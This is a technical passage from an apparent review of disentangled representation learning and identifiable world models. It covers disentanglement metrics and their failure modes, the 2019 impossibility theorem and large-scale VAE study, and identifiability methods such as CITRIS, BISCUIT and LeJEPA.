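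Across the models that Hsu and colleagues trained to test their quantized autoencoder, the rank correlations between corresponding parts of InfoMEC and DCI were 0.80 for modularity, 0.77 for explicitness and 0.59 for compactness. The first two are high enough that a large difference in one metric will usually appear in the other. The compactness correlation is too low for that, and two continuous autoencoders scored better than the quantized one on InfoC but worse on $C$. Agreement between other metrics can be much worse. Carbonneau and colleagues trained 36 versions of the β-VAE, a VAE with an adjustable weight on its KL term, on each of two image datasets and ranked them by each metric. Many pairs of rankings were only weakly related, and some were negatively correlated. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) had already attributed such disagreements to the metrics reflecting different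 characteristics.

Noise can also get a high MCC when there are many latents and few frames, because the matching picks the best of many chance correlations. With $m$ latents and $n$ frames, Joshi and colleagues show that the expected score of a random encoder grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\log m / n}$. In one simulation with half as many latents as frames, random numbers had an MCC of 0.83. They consider MCC unreliable once $m/n$ reaches about 0.1. By that standard, a latent state with 1,000 entries needs more than 10,000 labelled frames. They recommend always reporting the score of a random encoder as a baseline. Their study does not cover discrete factors or encoders that sample their output, both of which are common in world models with categorical latents.

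### The list of factors

All of these scores also depend on which factors the researcher has labelled. If a gridworld model has a latent for the lamp but the lamp isn't labelled, that latent carries no information about any labelled factor. DCI gives it almost no weight. InfoM includes it because it varies, and scores it by dividing one estimation error by the sum of several. Ridgeway and Mozer's score has the same weakness. Carbonneau and colleagues found that when a model encoded eight factors perfectly, this score fell as they labelled fewer of them.

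Listing too many factors also lowers the score. If the researcher adds "the gap is passable", which is true exactly when the door is open, the door latent determines two listed factors. With four equally likely states of door and key, the door latent's column is $(1, 1, 0)$, and the InfoM of the perfect encoding falls from 1 to 0.625. Joshi and colleagues measured a similar drop in $D$ when one factor was a function of another. Their example is an electric circuit, in which current and resistance determine the voltage, so a researcher could reasonably list two, three or four factors.

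A high modularity score also does not mean that the latent state contains all the factors. A model whose only latent is the door has an InfoM of 1, and detecting that the key is missing requires InfoE. MCC cannot detect missing factors because it averages over matched pairs. Joshi and colleagues kept one factor out of ten and still obtained an MCC of 1.0.

### What counts as one latent in a vector code

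Vector quantization raises a prior question, which is what to put in the columns. Suppose a codebook has four entries for the four combinations of door and key, and training has placed them at the corners of a square:

$$(0,0),\quad (0,1),\quad (1,0),\quad (1,1).$$

The same model has an InfoM of 0 or 1 depending on what is scored as the latent. The entry's index is a single four-valued latent that encodes both factors, so InfoM is 0. If the two coordinates are the latents, the first encodes the door and the second the key, so InfoM is 1. Unlike the index, the coordinates preserve the fact that two entries share a value. Real codebooks seldom line up with the axes this neatly. A piece of the code that represents only the door might differ in all 64 coordinates between "open" and "closed". Scoring the coordinates would then give 64 copies of the door, with high modularity and very low compactness.

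Hsu and colleagues score the vector-quantized autoencoder in their comparison by its codebook indices, although its decoder receives the codebook vectors. They say that one version, trained with strong weight decay, comes close to their scalar-quantized model on InfoMEC only because they score the indices. Someone editing the latent state has to work with whole codebook entries and cannot move smoothly from one value of a factor to the next.

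Gendron, Witbrock and Dobbie (2023), in *Disentanglement of Latent Representations via Causal Interventions*, decided that DCI and SAP could not be applied to their model. Its latent state is a grid of vectors, each describing part of the image, so no fixed column corresponds to a factor such as an object's colour. They left a metric for such codes to future work and tested the model by intervening on it.

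### Interventions, rollouts and sequences

Intervening on a latent can reveal mixing that the NMI table does not show. In the XOR encoding, changing only the key latent changes both the key and the door in the decoded picture.

In a world model, the researcher can also run the transition model from the edited state, which is called a rollout. Suppose the agent stands at the closed door with the key, and the researcher edits the door latent to "open" and has the model predict the result of three steps to the right. The agent walks through the doorway in this rollout but stays where it is in a rollout without the edit. The agent's column should differ between the two because it depends on the door, so a test that required every other factor to stay the same would penalise a correct model. It is better to compare the edited rollout with the simulator's output, given the same edit and actions.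 A discrepancy in the first decoded frame suggests mixed latents or a poor decoder, while one that appears only later suggests a problem in the transition model. The researcher must also avoid edits that create impossible states. If the training data never included an open door without a key, the model's prediction from that state is weak evidence of how it represents the door or the key.

Gendron and colleagues come close to such a test. They trained their model on pairs of images that differ in one factor, with the change labelled as an action. They then applied the same action repeatedly, each time to the model's previous output. On Shapes3D, a dataset of rendered objects in a room, image quality held up and usually only the intended factor changed. However, changing the object's shape slightly altered the background near it, and such errors can carry over into later outputs. In a second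 test, the model had to identify which factor had changed between two images. It was right for 94 per cent of pairs on Cars3D (rendered cars), 90 per cent on Shapes3D, 82 per cent on Sprites (animated characters) and 58 per cent on DSprites (simple two-dimensional shapes). This approach works for any kind of code, but it scores the transition model and the latents together, and the set of actions must be known beforehand. In *GDLAM*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly record how every group of action-encoding latents responds to a change in one group.

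In *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic*, Barami, Berman and colleagues (2025) built what they describe as the first standard benchmark for separating many factors in sequences. It includes six methods, ten metrics and six datasets of video, audio and air-quality measurements. The factors are either static, like a character's hair colour, or dynamic, like its movement. Some metrics swap part of the latent state between two sequences, or replace it with a random sample, and use a classifier to check whether only the intended factor changed. Three adapt DCI by flattening the latents from all time steps into one vector. The last three, for video only, measure whether static factors stay constant through a generated sequence.

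Since one factor may occupy several latents, the benchmark must first find which latents belong to which factor. It either trains a predictor for each factor and identifies the important latents, or swaps sets of latents and observes what changes in the output. For one existing method, this automatic matching raised the main swap score from 0.69 to 0.70 and the sampling score from 0.67 to 0.71 compared with matching by hand. The gains are small, but they show that part of a model's score can come from the matching procedure. Where no labels exist, the benchmark can also use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to label videos and judge the results. This avoids hand labelling but adds that model's mistakes to the score.

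The benchmark can test whether a latent state separates hair colour from movement. Its sequences have no actions, so it can't test whether the latent for a door changes correctly when an agent opens the door.

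## The 2019 study of 12,000 models and the impossibility theorem

By 2018, researchers had proposed several ways to learn disentangled latents from unlabelled images, nearly all of them variants of the VAE. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that no such method can work for all possible data, then trained more than 12,000 models to see how the methods did in practice. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019, and much of the later research responds to it.

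### The theorem and its proof

One can always mix a set of independent factors into new variables that are also independent and have the same distribution, even though each new variable depends on every old factor. The mixing is invertible, so the new variables can generate the same images. The images alone therefore provide no evidence about which set an algorithm should recover.

Formally, let $z$ have $d > 1$ components and a density $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ from the range of $z$ to itself such that

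$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \ \text{ for all } i, j \text{ and almost every } u, \qquad P(f(z) \le u) = P(z \le u) \ \text{ for all } u.$$

The proof constructs $f$ explicitly. A function $g$ replaces each factor by its percentile, which gives independent variables spread evenly between 0 and 1. A second function $h$ turns each percentile into the standard Gaussian value at that percentile. The result is a set of independent standard Gaussians, whose joint distribution stays the same under any rotation or reflection. The third step therefore multiplies them by an orthogonal matrix $A$ with no zero entries, which mixes them all. Undoing the first two steps restores the original distribution:

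$$f = g^{-1} \circ h^{-1} \circ A \circ h \circ g.$$

Take pictures of a disc whose position and brightness are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.6 \\ -0.6 & -0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A disc at position 0.5 with brightness 0.9 has the new coordinates (0.22, 0.15). Moving it to position 0.7 without changing its brightness gives (0.36, 0.09), so both new coordinates change. A decoder that first applies $f^{-1}$ always draws the right disc. A latent state that is disentangled for position and brightness is entangled for the new coordinates, and the pictures fit both descriptions equally well.

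The theorem covers only continuous, independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. With discrete factors, the ambiguity disappears in some cases. It remains if all four combinations of door and key are equally common, because $d$ XOR $k$ and $k$ are then again two independent fair variables, so the XOR encoding from the previous section is a mixture of this kind. But suppose the door is open with probability 0.3 and, independently, the agent holds the key with probability 0.6. The four combinations then have probabilities 0.18, 0.12, 0.42 and 0.28, and the only way to encode them in two independent two-valued latents is to use one latent for the door and one for the key. The ambiguity remains in the study's own datasets, where the factors were discrete but uniformly distributed, because any reshuffling of equally likely combinations preserves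 the distribution.

### Total correlation and the penalties

All the methods in the study modify the KL term of the VAE. Averaged over images, that term is

$$K = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) = I(x; z) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where $q(z)$ is the distribution of the latents over the whole dataset. The first part is the information the latents carry about the image. With an independent prior, the second part splits again into a penalty on each latent's own distribution and the total correlation,

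$$\mathrm{TC} = \mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big) = \sum_j H(z_j) - H(z).$$

Total correlation measures how far the latents are from independence, and it is zero only when they are independent. For two latents, it equals their mutual information. In frames gathered by an agent, the states of the door and key are dependent, so a perfect encoding of them has a total correlation above zero, and a penalty on total correlation would increase its loss.

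In the table, $D(M) = \lambda_{od}\sum_{i \neq j} M_{ij}^2 + \lambda_d \sum_i (M_{ii} - 1)^2$ measures how far a covariance matrix $M$ is from the identity.

| Method | Penalty added to the reconstruction loss | Strengths tested |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | $\beta K$ | $\beta$ from 1 to 16 |
| AnnealedVAE | $\gamma\,\lvert K - C \rvert$, with $C$ rising during training | final $C$ from 5 to 100 |
| FactorVAE | $K + \gamma\,\mathrm{TC}$ | $\gamma$ from 10 to 100 |
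| β-TCVAE | As FactorVAE, with another estimate of TC | $\beta$ from 1 to 10 |
| DIP-VAE-I | $K + D$ of the encoder's means | $\lambda_{od}$ from 1 to 50 |
| DIP-VAE-II | $K + D$ of the sampled latents | $\lambda_{od}$ from 1 to 50 |

With $\beta = 1$, the β-VAE is an ordinary VAE. A larger $\beta$ pushes the latents towards independence but also makes them carry less information. AnnealedVAE gradually raises the limit on how much information the latents carry, so that the encoder can learn one factor at a time, starting with the one that most improves reconstruction. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise total correlation, a measure of dependence between the latents, without the extra penalty on information. Computing total correlation exactly would require the whole training set. FactorVAE instead trains a classifier to tell real latent vectors from ones whose entries come from different images,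 while β-TCVAE uses a biased estimate from each batch. The two DIP-VAEs penalise only correlations between pairs of latents, which are easier to compute.

None of these penalties gets around the theorem. Position and brightness have a total correlation of zero, and so do the mixed coordinates.

### What 12,600 training runs showed

Locatello and colleagues trained each of the six methods at six penalty strengths with 50 random seeds on seven image datasets, for a total of 12,600 runs. The seed determines the starting weights and the other random parts of training. Four of the datasets already existed: dSprites, Cars3D, Shapes3D and SmallNORB (photographs of toys). The other three were versions of dSprites with random colours, a noisy background, or patches of Munch's *The Scream* behind the shape. Every model used the same convolutional architecture and optimiser, with ten Gaussian latents.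 They scored each model on the BetaVAE, FactorVAE, MIG, DCI $D$ and SAP metrics and on Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity, all computed on the encoder's means.

The choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the seed accounted for the remaining 41. A run with a good seed and a poor penalty strength often beat one with a bad seed and a good penalty strength, and no method was consistently best. The share explained by method alone varied widely. It was 1 per cent for BetaVAE scores on Cars3D and 89 per cent on the *Scream* images, where AnnealedVAE did badly. Locatello and colleagues conclude that the method matters less than the seed and penalty strength. This is true of those two combined, but penalty strength alone added only 22 percentage points to the variance that the method explained.

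The penalties mostly made the sampled latents less correlated. But researchers usually use the encoder's means as the latent state, and for most methods the total correlation of the means rose as the penalty grew. One possible reason is that a strongly penalised encoder makes some latents almost entirely noise. The means of these latents vary very little but may still vary together, and the noise makes this hard to detect in the samples.

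Since seeds matter so much, a user needs a way to recognise a good run. None of reconstruction error, the KL term, the full training objective or total correlation consistently predicted the disentanglement scores. Locatello and colleagues also tested whether good settings transfer. They picked the method and penalty strength that scored best on one dataset, metric and seed, and compared that choice with a random model on another seed. The table shows how often the chosen setting did at least as well as the random model.

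| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same metric | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different metric | 62.6% | 54.9% |

A user without labels would realistically have to choose settings using a different dataset, and that choice was only slightly better than chance. Even the 80.7 per cent result requires labels for the dataset in question, and a user with a good setting still cannot tell good random seeds from bad ones.

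The last experiment tested the common claim that disentangled latents let a later model learn from fewer examples. The later model predicted the factors from the latents, and its efficiency was its accuracy with 100 training examples divided by its accuracy with 10,000. Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably go with higher efficiency, although DCI $D$ and MIG did on Shapes3D when the later model was an ensemble of decision trees. This is fairly weak evidence against the claim, because few of the models were well disentangled and the ratio can also be high when a latent state is so poor that more examples don't help, as happened with some AnnealedVAE models. The longer journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), says only that disentanglement does not seem to "necessarily" reduce the number of examples needed.

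### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds whatever process generated the data, but a method with a suitable inductive bias may still succeed on particular data. An inductive bias is any preference for some solutions over others that fit equally well, and it can come from the architecture, the loss or the optimiser. For example, a network that learns simple functions more easily might favour position and brightness, because a decoder for the mixed coordinates has to unmix them first. Locatello and colleagues likewise say that the model needs a bias towards certain solutions and the data need a structure that makes those solutions the right ones.

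The 2019 experiments tested no categorical or quantized latents, so they can't show whether discreteness is a useful bias. They also used still images with independent factors, without actions or time. Locatello and colleagues recommended studying interaction, temporal structure and weak supervision, which gives a model some information about the factors but not full labels.

### Pairs of images that differ in a few factors

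Several groups soon studied weak supervision. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement by Pairwise Similarities*, Chen and Batmanghelich (2019) had users mark whether two examples were alike in a given factor. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) worked out what a model can recover from labels for some factors, from pairs that share a factor, or from pairs ranked by a factor.

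The method in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) needs less information. The model is given pairs of images in which some factors have changed and the rest have not, with no labels for which ones changed. This helps because, in the disc example, moving the disc changed one true factor but both mixed coordinates, so a model with the mixed coordinates cannot account for pairs in which only one factor changes.

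Their theorem guarantees recovery of each factor, up to reordering and an invertible function of each, under several conditions. The factors must be continuous and independent, the map from factors to images must be smooth and invertible, and the number $k$ of changed factors must be fixed and known. The set of unchanged factors must also vary so that, for every factor, two randomly drawn sets sometimes share only that factor. This rules out data in which colour and shape always change together, because the two could not be told apart.

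The practical algorithm, Ada-GVAE, estimates which factors changed. It encodes both images and computes, for each latent, the KL divergence $\delta_i$ between the two encoder distributions. Latents below the threshold

$$\tau = \tfrac12\big(\max_i \delta_i + \min_i \delta_i\big)$$

count as unchanged, and the model replaces their two distributions with the average. With divergences of 0.1, 0.2 and 3.9, the threshold is 2.0, so the first two latents must take a shared value and only the third can describe the difference between the images. The rest of the loss is that of a β-VAE.

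Locatello and colleagues compared 6,000 weakly supervised models with 9,000 unsupervised ones on five datasets. The adaptive weakly supervised models had clearly higher DCI $D$, and they remained competitive even when the unsupervised models were selected using labels. The adaptive models could be selected without labels, because low reconstruction loss on the pairs correlated with good disentanglement. Disentanglement was better when fewer factors changed within a pair.

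The 2020 paper also has more positive results on usefulness. Classifiers built on models with higher disentanglement scores performed better when a factor took new values at test time, such as a new color after training only on red objects. In a visual reasoning puzzle, models with lower reconstruction loss did better with few training examples, but not with many. Reconstruction loss also reflects how much information the latents keep, so the puzzle result can't be credited to separation alone.

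Consecutive frames from an agent resemble these pairs because one action changes little, but the experiments drew the changed factors independently from a simulator. In the gridworld, independent draws would produce open doors without keys, which an agent never sees. The next section covers guarantees based on time and actions, which can allow for dependence between factors.

### How work of 2025 and 2026 treats the theorem

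Recent papers generally accept the theorem and look for assumptions that make it possible to recover the factors. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) starts from the theorem and describes additional observed variables as a central remedy. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) derives guarantees from how the factors act on the data, with minimal assumptions about the factors' distribution.

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, present their result as a challenge to the impossibility claim. They assume that small changes in different factors move the image in perpendicular directions,

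$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_i}^{\!\top} \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_j} = 0 \quad (i \neq j),$$

where $F$ maps factors to pixel values, and that every combination of factor values can occur. With some further technical conditions, these assumptions determine the factors even if they are correlated. The disc meets both: moving it brightens pixels at one edge and darkens them equally at the other, while raising its brightness affects both edges alike, so the two changes are perpendicular. The gridworld's door and key fail the second. The result is consistent with the 2019 theorem, which never excluded recovery under assumptions like these.

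Simon and colleagues also try to explain why the older methods partly succeed. A VAE's encoder adds noise to each latent separately, and earlier work had shown that this favours latents with perpendicular effects. To test this explanation, they replaced the encoder's distribution in a β-VAE with a more flexible one that allows correlated noise. The pressure towards an independent prior stayed the same, but average DCI $D$ fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D. The flexible encoder may have changed training in other ways too, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that penalising total correlation alone explains the older methods' success.

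A plain autoencoder can do well with a different assumption. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), including Locatello, assume independent, non-Gaussian factors and an image-generating process that roughly preserves distances. They train an autoencoder and then apply independent component analysis, which looks for a linear transformation that makes the latents as independent as possible. Average InfoM over four datasets rose from 0.39 to 0.65. The β-VAE scored lower on InfoM (0.59) but higher on InfoC (0.55 against 0.40). Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the distance assumption is hard to test, and they used labels to choose the strength of weight decay.

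Choosing models without labels remains difficult. *L-VAE* (2025) selects settings by BetaVAE score, which requires labels. *Variational views for self-supervised learning in radio astronomy* (2026) has no factor labels and sets $\beta$ to about 2.3 using visual inspection and a rule of thumb. Scores can also still vary widely with the random seed. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports DCI scores from 0.157 to 0.471 across seeds for the same β-VAE on dSprites, although FactorVAE was stable on Shapes3D.

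One way to choose between settings without labels is to train each with several seeds and prefer those whose models agree, as *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) does. However, agreement does not prove that the models are correct. Nelson and colleagues distinguish models that learn the same latents in every run from models that recover the true factors, and a consistent bias towards the wrong mixture would make models agree without recovering those factors.

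## Recovering factors from time and actions: identifiable world models

The impossibility theorem applies to unordered images. A world model trains on sequences of frames and the actions the agent took between them, and this extra information can rule out mixed encodings that perfectly fit the individual frames. The resulting guarantee, called identifiability, is that every model that perfectly fits the data recovers the true factors, up to a stated class of transformations.

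Much of this work belongs to nonlinear independent component analysis (nonlinear ICA), the problem of recovering independent variables after an unknown nonlinear function has mixed them. How useful a guarantee is for obtaining separate latents depends on which transformations of the factors it leaves undetermined. Per-latent recovery leaves open only the order of the latents and an invertible function of each factor. Under affine recovery, the latents are $z = Ls + b$, where $s$ is the vector of true factors and $L$ is some invertible matrix, so each latent can still mix all the factors.

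### How two actions rule out mixed encodings

Suppose again that all four combinations of door and key are equally common. The encodings $(d, k)$ and $(d \text{ XOR } k,\; k)$ then fit the frames equally well. If the agent picks up the key while the door is closed, the first encoding goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), and the second from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The action changes one latent of the true encoding and both of the mixed one.

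Opening the door does not distinguish these two, because it changes only the first latent in both. It does rule out a different mixture, $(d,\; d \text{ XOR } k)$, which picking up the key does not. So the data must include both actions, and the learner needs a bias toward encodings in which an action changes few latents.

Random transitions can provide that reason. Suppose the agent fails at one pickup in ten. In the mixed encoding, either both latents flip or neither does, so they share about 0.47 bits of information even when the previous state and the action are known. A transition model that predicts each latent separately given the past cannot represent this dependence, so its loss is at least 0.47 bits higher at every such pickup. If pickups never failed, the mixed encoding would not increase the loss, because two certain outcomes are independent.

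### CITRIS: interventions with known targets

Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2022), in *CITRIS*, consider sequences in which something outside the system sometimes intervenes on a factor, changing the rule for its next value. The model must know which factors each intervention targeted, but not the values they took. A binary vector $I^{t+1}$ records the targets, and the transition model has the form

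$$p(z^{t+1} \mid z^t, I^{t+1}) = \prod_{i=0}^{K} p\big(z^{t+1}_{\psi_i} \mid z^t, I_i^{t+1}\big).$$

A learned function $\psi$ assigns each latent to one of the $K$ factors or to a remainder group, numbered 0, which has no target. Each group's prediction can use the whole previous state but only the group's own target. Suppose the door's group also contained the lamp. When someone switched the lamp without touching the door, the group would change although its target was 0. The model could not predict the change, so its likelihood would drop.

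The guarantee assumes that the image determines all the factors and any observation noise. It also assumes that the factors influence one another only from one time step to the next, by rules that stay the same over time, and that no intervention target is a deterministic function of another. Under these assumptions, among the models with the highest likelihood, the one that puts the most information in the remainder group recovers the part of each factor that interventions affect.

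That part can be smaller than the factor a researcher had in mind. Lippe and colleagues describe a ball in one of two boxes and an intervention that moves it to the same position in the other box. CITRIS would assign "which box" to the ball's group and leave the position within the box in the remainder. CITRIS also separates factors only between groups, so the three coordinates of an object's position may be mixed within their group.

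CITRIS cannot in general separate two factors if every intervention targets both or neither. For instance, if a ball's horizontal and vertical positions are Gaussian with the same dynamics, any two perpendicular axes describe its motion equally well. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) states that separating each pair of factors requires an intervention that affects only one of the two.

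The main experiment used rendered objects with seven factors: position, rotation, shape, three hues and the rotation of a spotlight. At each step, every factor had a 10 per cent chance of an intervention. Lippe and colleagues scored the result by training a small network to predict every factor from each group of latents. In the table, the first number in each pair is the average $R^2$ for a group's own factor (ideally 1). The second averages each group's highest $R^2$ for any other factor (ideally 0). The factors were independent in the test frames, which avoids the problem of correlated evaluation data.

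| Model | Teapot only | Seven shapes |
|---|---|---|
| SlowVAE | 0.65 / 0.20 | 0.61 / 0.23 |
| iVAE* | 0.78 / 0.21 | 0.80 / 0.29 |
| CITRIS-VAE | 0.96 / 0.02 | 0.89 / 0.10 |
| CITRIS-NF | 0.98 / 0.01 | 0.98 / 0.04 |

SlowVAE assumes that the factors are independent, but here they were not. The adapted iVAE receives the same targets as CITRIS but lets every latent depend on all of them. CITRIS-NF starts from an ordinary pretrained autoencoder and learns an invertible network that rearranges the autoencoder's latents. After training on five shapes, CITRIS-NF scored 0.94 and 0.15 on two shapes it had not seen.

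The theorem may explain less of these results than the table suggests. CITRIS also trains a classifier to predict the intervention targets from the latents, which the theorem does not require. Without the classifier, CITRIS-VAE's scores on the teapot fell to 0.79 and 0.15, close to those of iVAE*. The structured transition model has the right optimum in theory, but training seems to need extra help to get near it.

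CITRIS also makes a strong assumption by requiring known intervention targets. In the gridworld, a researcher would have to label "pick up" as an intervention on the key and "open" as one on the door. Someone who can do that already has a list of factors, so CITRIS is poorly suited to discovering unsuspected ones.

### BISCUIT: the targets stay unknown

Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, in *BISCUIT* (2023), drop the need for target labels. The model sees the action $R^t$ and learns for itself which factors it affects. The key assumption is that each factor has only two rules for its next value, one for when the agent interacts with it and one for when it does not:

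$$p(C^t \mid C^{t-1}, R^t) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} p\big(C^t_i \mid C^{t-1}, I^t_i\big), \qquad I^t_i = f_i(R^t, C^{t-1}) \in \{0, 1\}.$$

Here $C^t$ holds the true factors. The switch $I^t_i$ can depend on the previous state, so a robot arm can affect an object only when the arm is close enough to touch it.

Limiting each factor to two rules excludes rotations that Gaussian noise would otherwise allow. Suppose two factors have equal noise variance, and an interaction raises a factor's mean by 1. From a given previous state, each factor's mean is then either 0 or 1. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the first new variable, $(C_1 + C_2)/\sqrt2$, has a mean of 0, 0.71 or 1.41, depending on which interactions occur. The second has a mean of −0.71, 0 or 0.71. The rotated model does not fit because a binary interaction can produce only two means for each variable.

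BISCUIT guarantees per-latent recovery under two main conditions. First, the interactions must affect the factors in sufficiently varied ways. An interaction can do this by changing the shape of a factor's distribution, for example its variance. If it only shifts the mean, the size of the shift must depend on the previous state, and differently for each factor. Second, the factors must have distinct interaction patterns, meaning that in every previous state, no switch is a deterministic function of another across the available actions. If the switches do not depend on the previous state, $\lfloor \log_2 K \rfloor + 2$ different actions can be enough for $K$ factors, which is four actions for five factors and eight for a hundred. Earlier methods of this kind needed a number of actions that grows linearly with the number of factors.

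The gridworld fails the second condition almost everywhere. The lamp's switch is always off because no action affects the lamp. In an empty part of the room, no action affects the key or the door either, so their switches are constant too. Recovery may still be possible, since the theorem gives only sufficient conditions and picking up the key still exposes the XOR encoding. The sparse-dynamics approach of Lachapelle and colleagues may suit this environment better. Lippe and colleagues describe it as requiring that no two factors depend on the same set of previous factors, and all five gridworld factors have different sets.

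Lippe and colleagues report that BISCUIT identified both the factors and the interactions on three robotics-inspired benchmarks. They also applied it to iTHOR, a simulated 3D environment with objects such as a microwave and a plate, where it could render combinations of factor values absent from training. In *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues report a related result using pairs of observations from before and after random interventions, again without knowing which factors were intervened on.

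### IFactor: guarantees for groups of factors

*Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization* (Liu et al., 2023) introduces IFactor, which divides the latent state into the same four groups as *CausalDreamer*, by controllability and relevance to reward. Its identifiability guarantee is blockwise, so it separates the groups but not the factors within each group. The earlier Denoised MDPs uses the same two distinctions and aims to keep only information that is both controllable and relevant to reward.

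Actions partly reveal the first distinction in the data, because the key's next value depends on the action and the lamp's does not. But allowing only the controllable group to respond to actions is not enough to separate the two. The latent $k + l$ also responds when the agent picks up the key, so the controllable group can include information about the lamp without making predictions worse. To exclude the lamp, training must also favor a small controllable group.

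Relevance to reward also depends on the task. If the task changed to reaching the door only while the lamp was lit, the lamp would move to a different group even though the environment's dynamics stayed the same. An interpretability researcher would therefore have to check which task had defined the groups.

### Joint-embedding models recover a rotation

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), such as LeWM, predicts one latent state from another without reconstructing the image. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (May 2026) gave what they describe as the first identifiability result for JEPAs. They analyse LeJEPA, which pulls the latents of related observations together while the SIGReg regulariser pushes the overall distribution of latents towards independent standard Gaussians.

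Their main theorem assumes $N$ independent Gaussian factors that all change at the same rate:

$$s' = \rho s + \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is independent Gaussian noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between successive values. If $h$ is the map from true factors to latents and its output has the required Gaussian distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h(s') - h(s)\|^2 \ge 2(1-\rho)N,$$

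with equality only if $h(s) = Qs$ for an orthogonal matrix $Q$, which is a rotation or reflection.

The proof splits each latent into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher parts. Between successive observations, the linear part has correlation $\rho$, the quadratic part $\rho^2$, the cubic part $\rho^3$, and so on. With $\rho = 0.9$, a latent whose variance is 80 per cent linear and 20 per cent quadratic has a correlation of $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.81 = 0.882$, compared with 0.9 for a purely linear latent. Any nonlinear distortion therefore increases the loss, but rotating the axes does not.

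Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse. Among worlds with independent factors, stationary dynamics and additive noise, LeJEPA guarantees linear recovery only when the factors are Gaussian. Researchers can normally use linear ICA to separate a linear mixture of independent factors, as Nelson and colleagues did with their autoencoder. But linear ICA needs the factors to be non-Gaussian, so it cannot separate them in the one case where LeJEPA's linear recovery is guaranteed.

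Recorded actions could in principle identify the missing axes. If an action adds 1 to the first factor and leaves the others unchanged, it shifts the latent state by the first column of $Q$, which reveals that factor's direction. But the recovery theorem uses only pairs of observations, without actions.

The equal rates of change also matter. Suppose two factors have correlations of 0.9 and 0.5. Every rotation of them has the same total, 1.4, so the different speeds do not remove the rotation. They also create a new problem if training requires only that the latents be uncorrelated and have unit variance. The first factor and a rescaled version of its square meet that requirement, with a total correlation of $0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71$. The loss is therefore lower when the latents encode the slow factor twice and drop the fast one. A perfectly enforced SIGReg would rule this pair out because it is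 not jointly Gaussian.

Klindt and colleagues prove an approximate version for imperfect training. With perfect whitening and an excess loss of $\delta$, the mean squared distance from the best rotation is at most $D + D^2$, where $D = \delta / (2\rho(1-\rho))$. For $\delta = 0.018$, the bound is 0.11 at $\rho = 0.9$ but about 1.74 at $\rho = 0.99$, so it becomes weak when frames are so close in time that they hardly differ.

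Another of their theorems shows that planning in the rotated latents gives the same actions and costs as planning with the true factors, if the cost does not change under rotation. A fixed cost function meets this condition only if it depends on nothing about the state except its distance from the origin. A cost for leaving the door closed depends on one particular factor, so it would have to be rewritten in the rotated coordinates.

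Splitting a JEPA's latents into perpendicular subspaces does not fix the axes either. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *JEPA-Anything* with learned projections, each with its own predictor. They show that the parts together preserve all the information in the latent state, but this holds for any set of perpendicular subspaces, including ones that mix key and door. On a version of Pong, the method reduced prediction error for single interventions by 34.8 per cent compared with a matched JEPA. This is evidence of better prediction, but little evidence that each part carries one factor.

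### world2vec and its two recovery scores

Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026), in *world2vec*, try to turn this kind of theory into a working world model. Their encoder takes three consecutive observations $X_n$, and the dynamics model $\hat f$ predicts the latent state's rate of change. From a starting point $\hat z_{n,0} = h(X_n)$, the model predicts $J$ steps ahead and training minimises

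$$\mathbb{E}_n\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{J} w_j\, \|h(X_{n+j}) - \hat z_{n,j}\|^2\Big] + \lambda \mathcal R, \qquad \hat z_{n,j+1} = \hat z_{n,j} + \Delta t\, \hat f(\hat z_{n,j}, a_{n+j}).$$

The term $\mathcal R$ prevents the encoder from giving the same output for every observation. One version, world2vec-sigreg, uses SIGReg for this, and the other, world2vec-dcl, pushes the latents of different observations apart. Neither version uses rewards or reconstructs images.

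To measure recovery in a simulator, Schmidt and colleagues fit the affine map $(A, b)$ that best predicts the true state $s$ from the latents, then score

$$\mathrm{iLat} = R^2\big(s_t,\; A z_t + b\big), \qquad \mathrm{iDyn}_j = R^2\big(s_{t+j},\; A \hat z_{t,j} + b\big).$$

The first score measures recovery of the state. The second uses the same map to check whether the model's predictions follow the true dynamics.

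Both scores, like a linear probe, cannot detect mixing. If we replace every latent state $z$ with $Mz$, for any invertible matrix $M$, and transform the dynamics to match, the map $AM^{-1}$ gives the same predictions, so both scores stay the same. The mixed latents $x + 4k$ and $x - 4k$ would get perfect scores if the model predicted them correctly.

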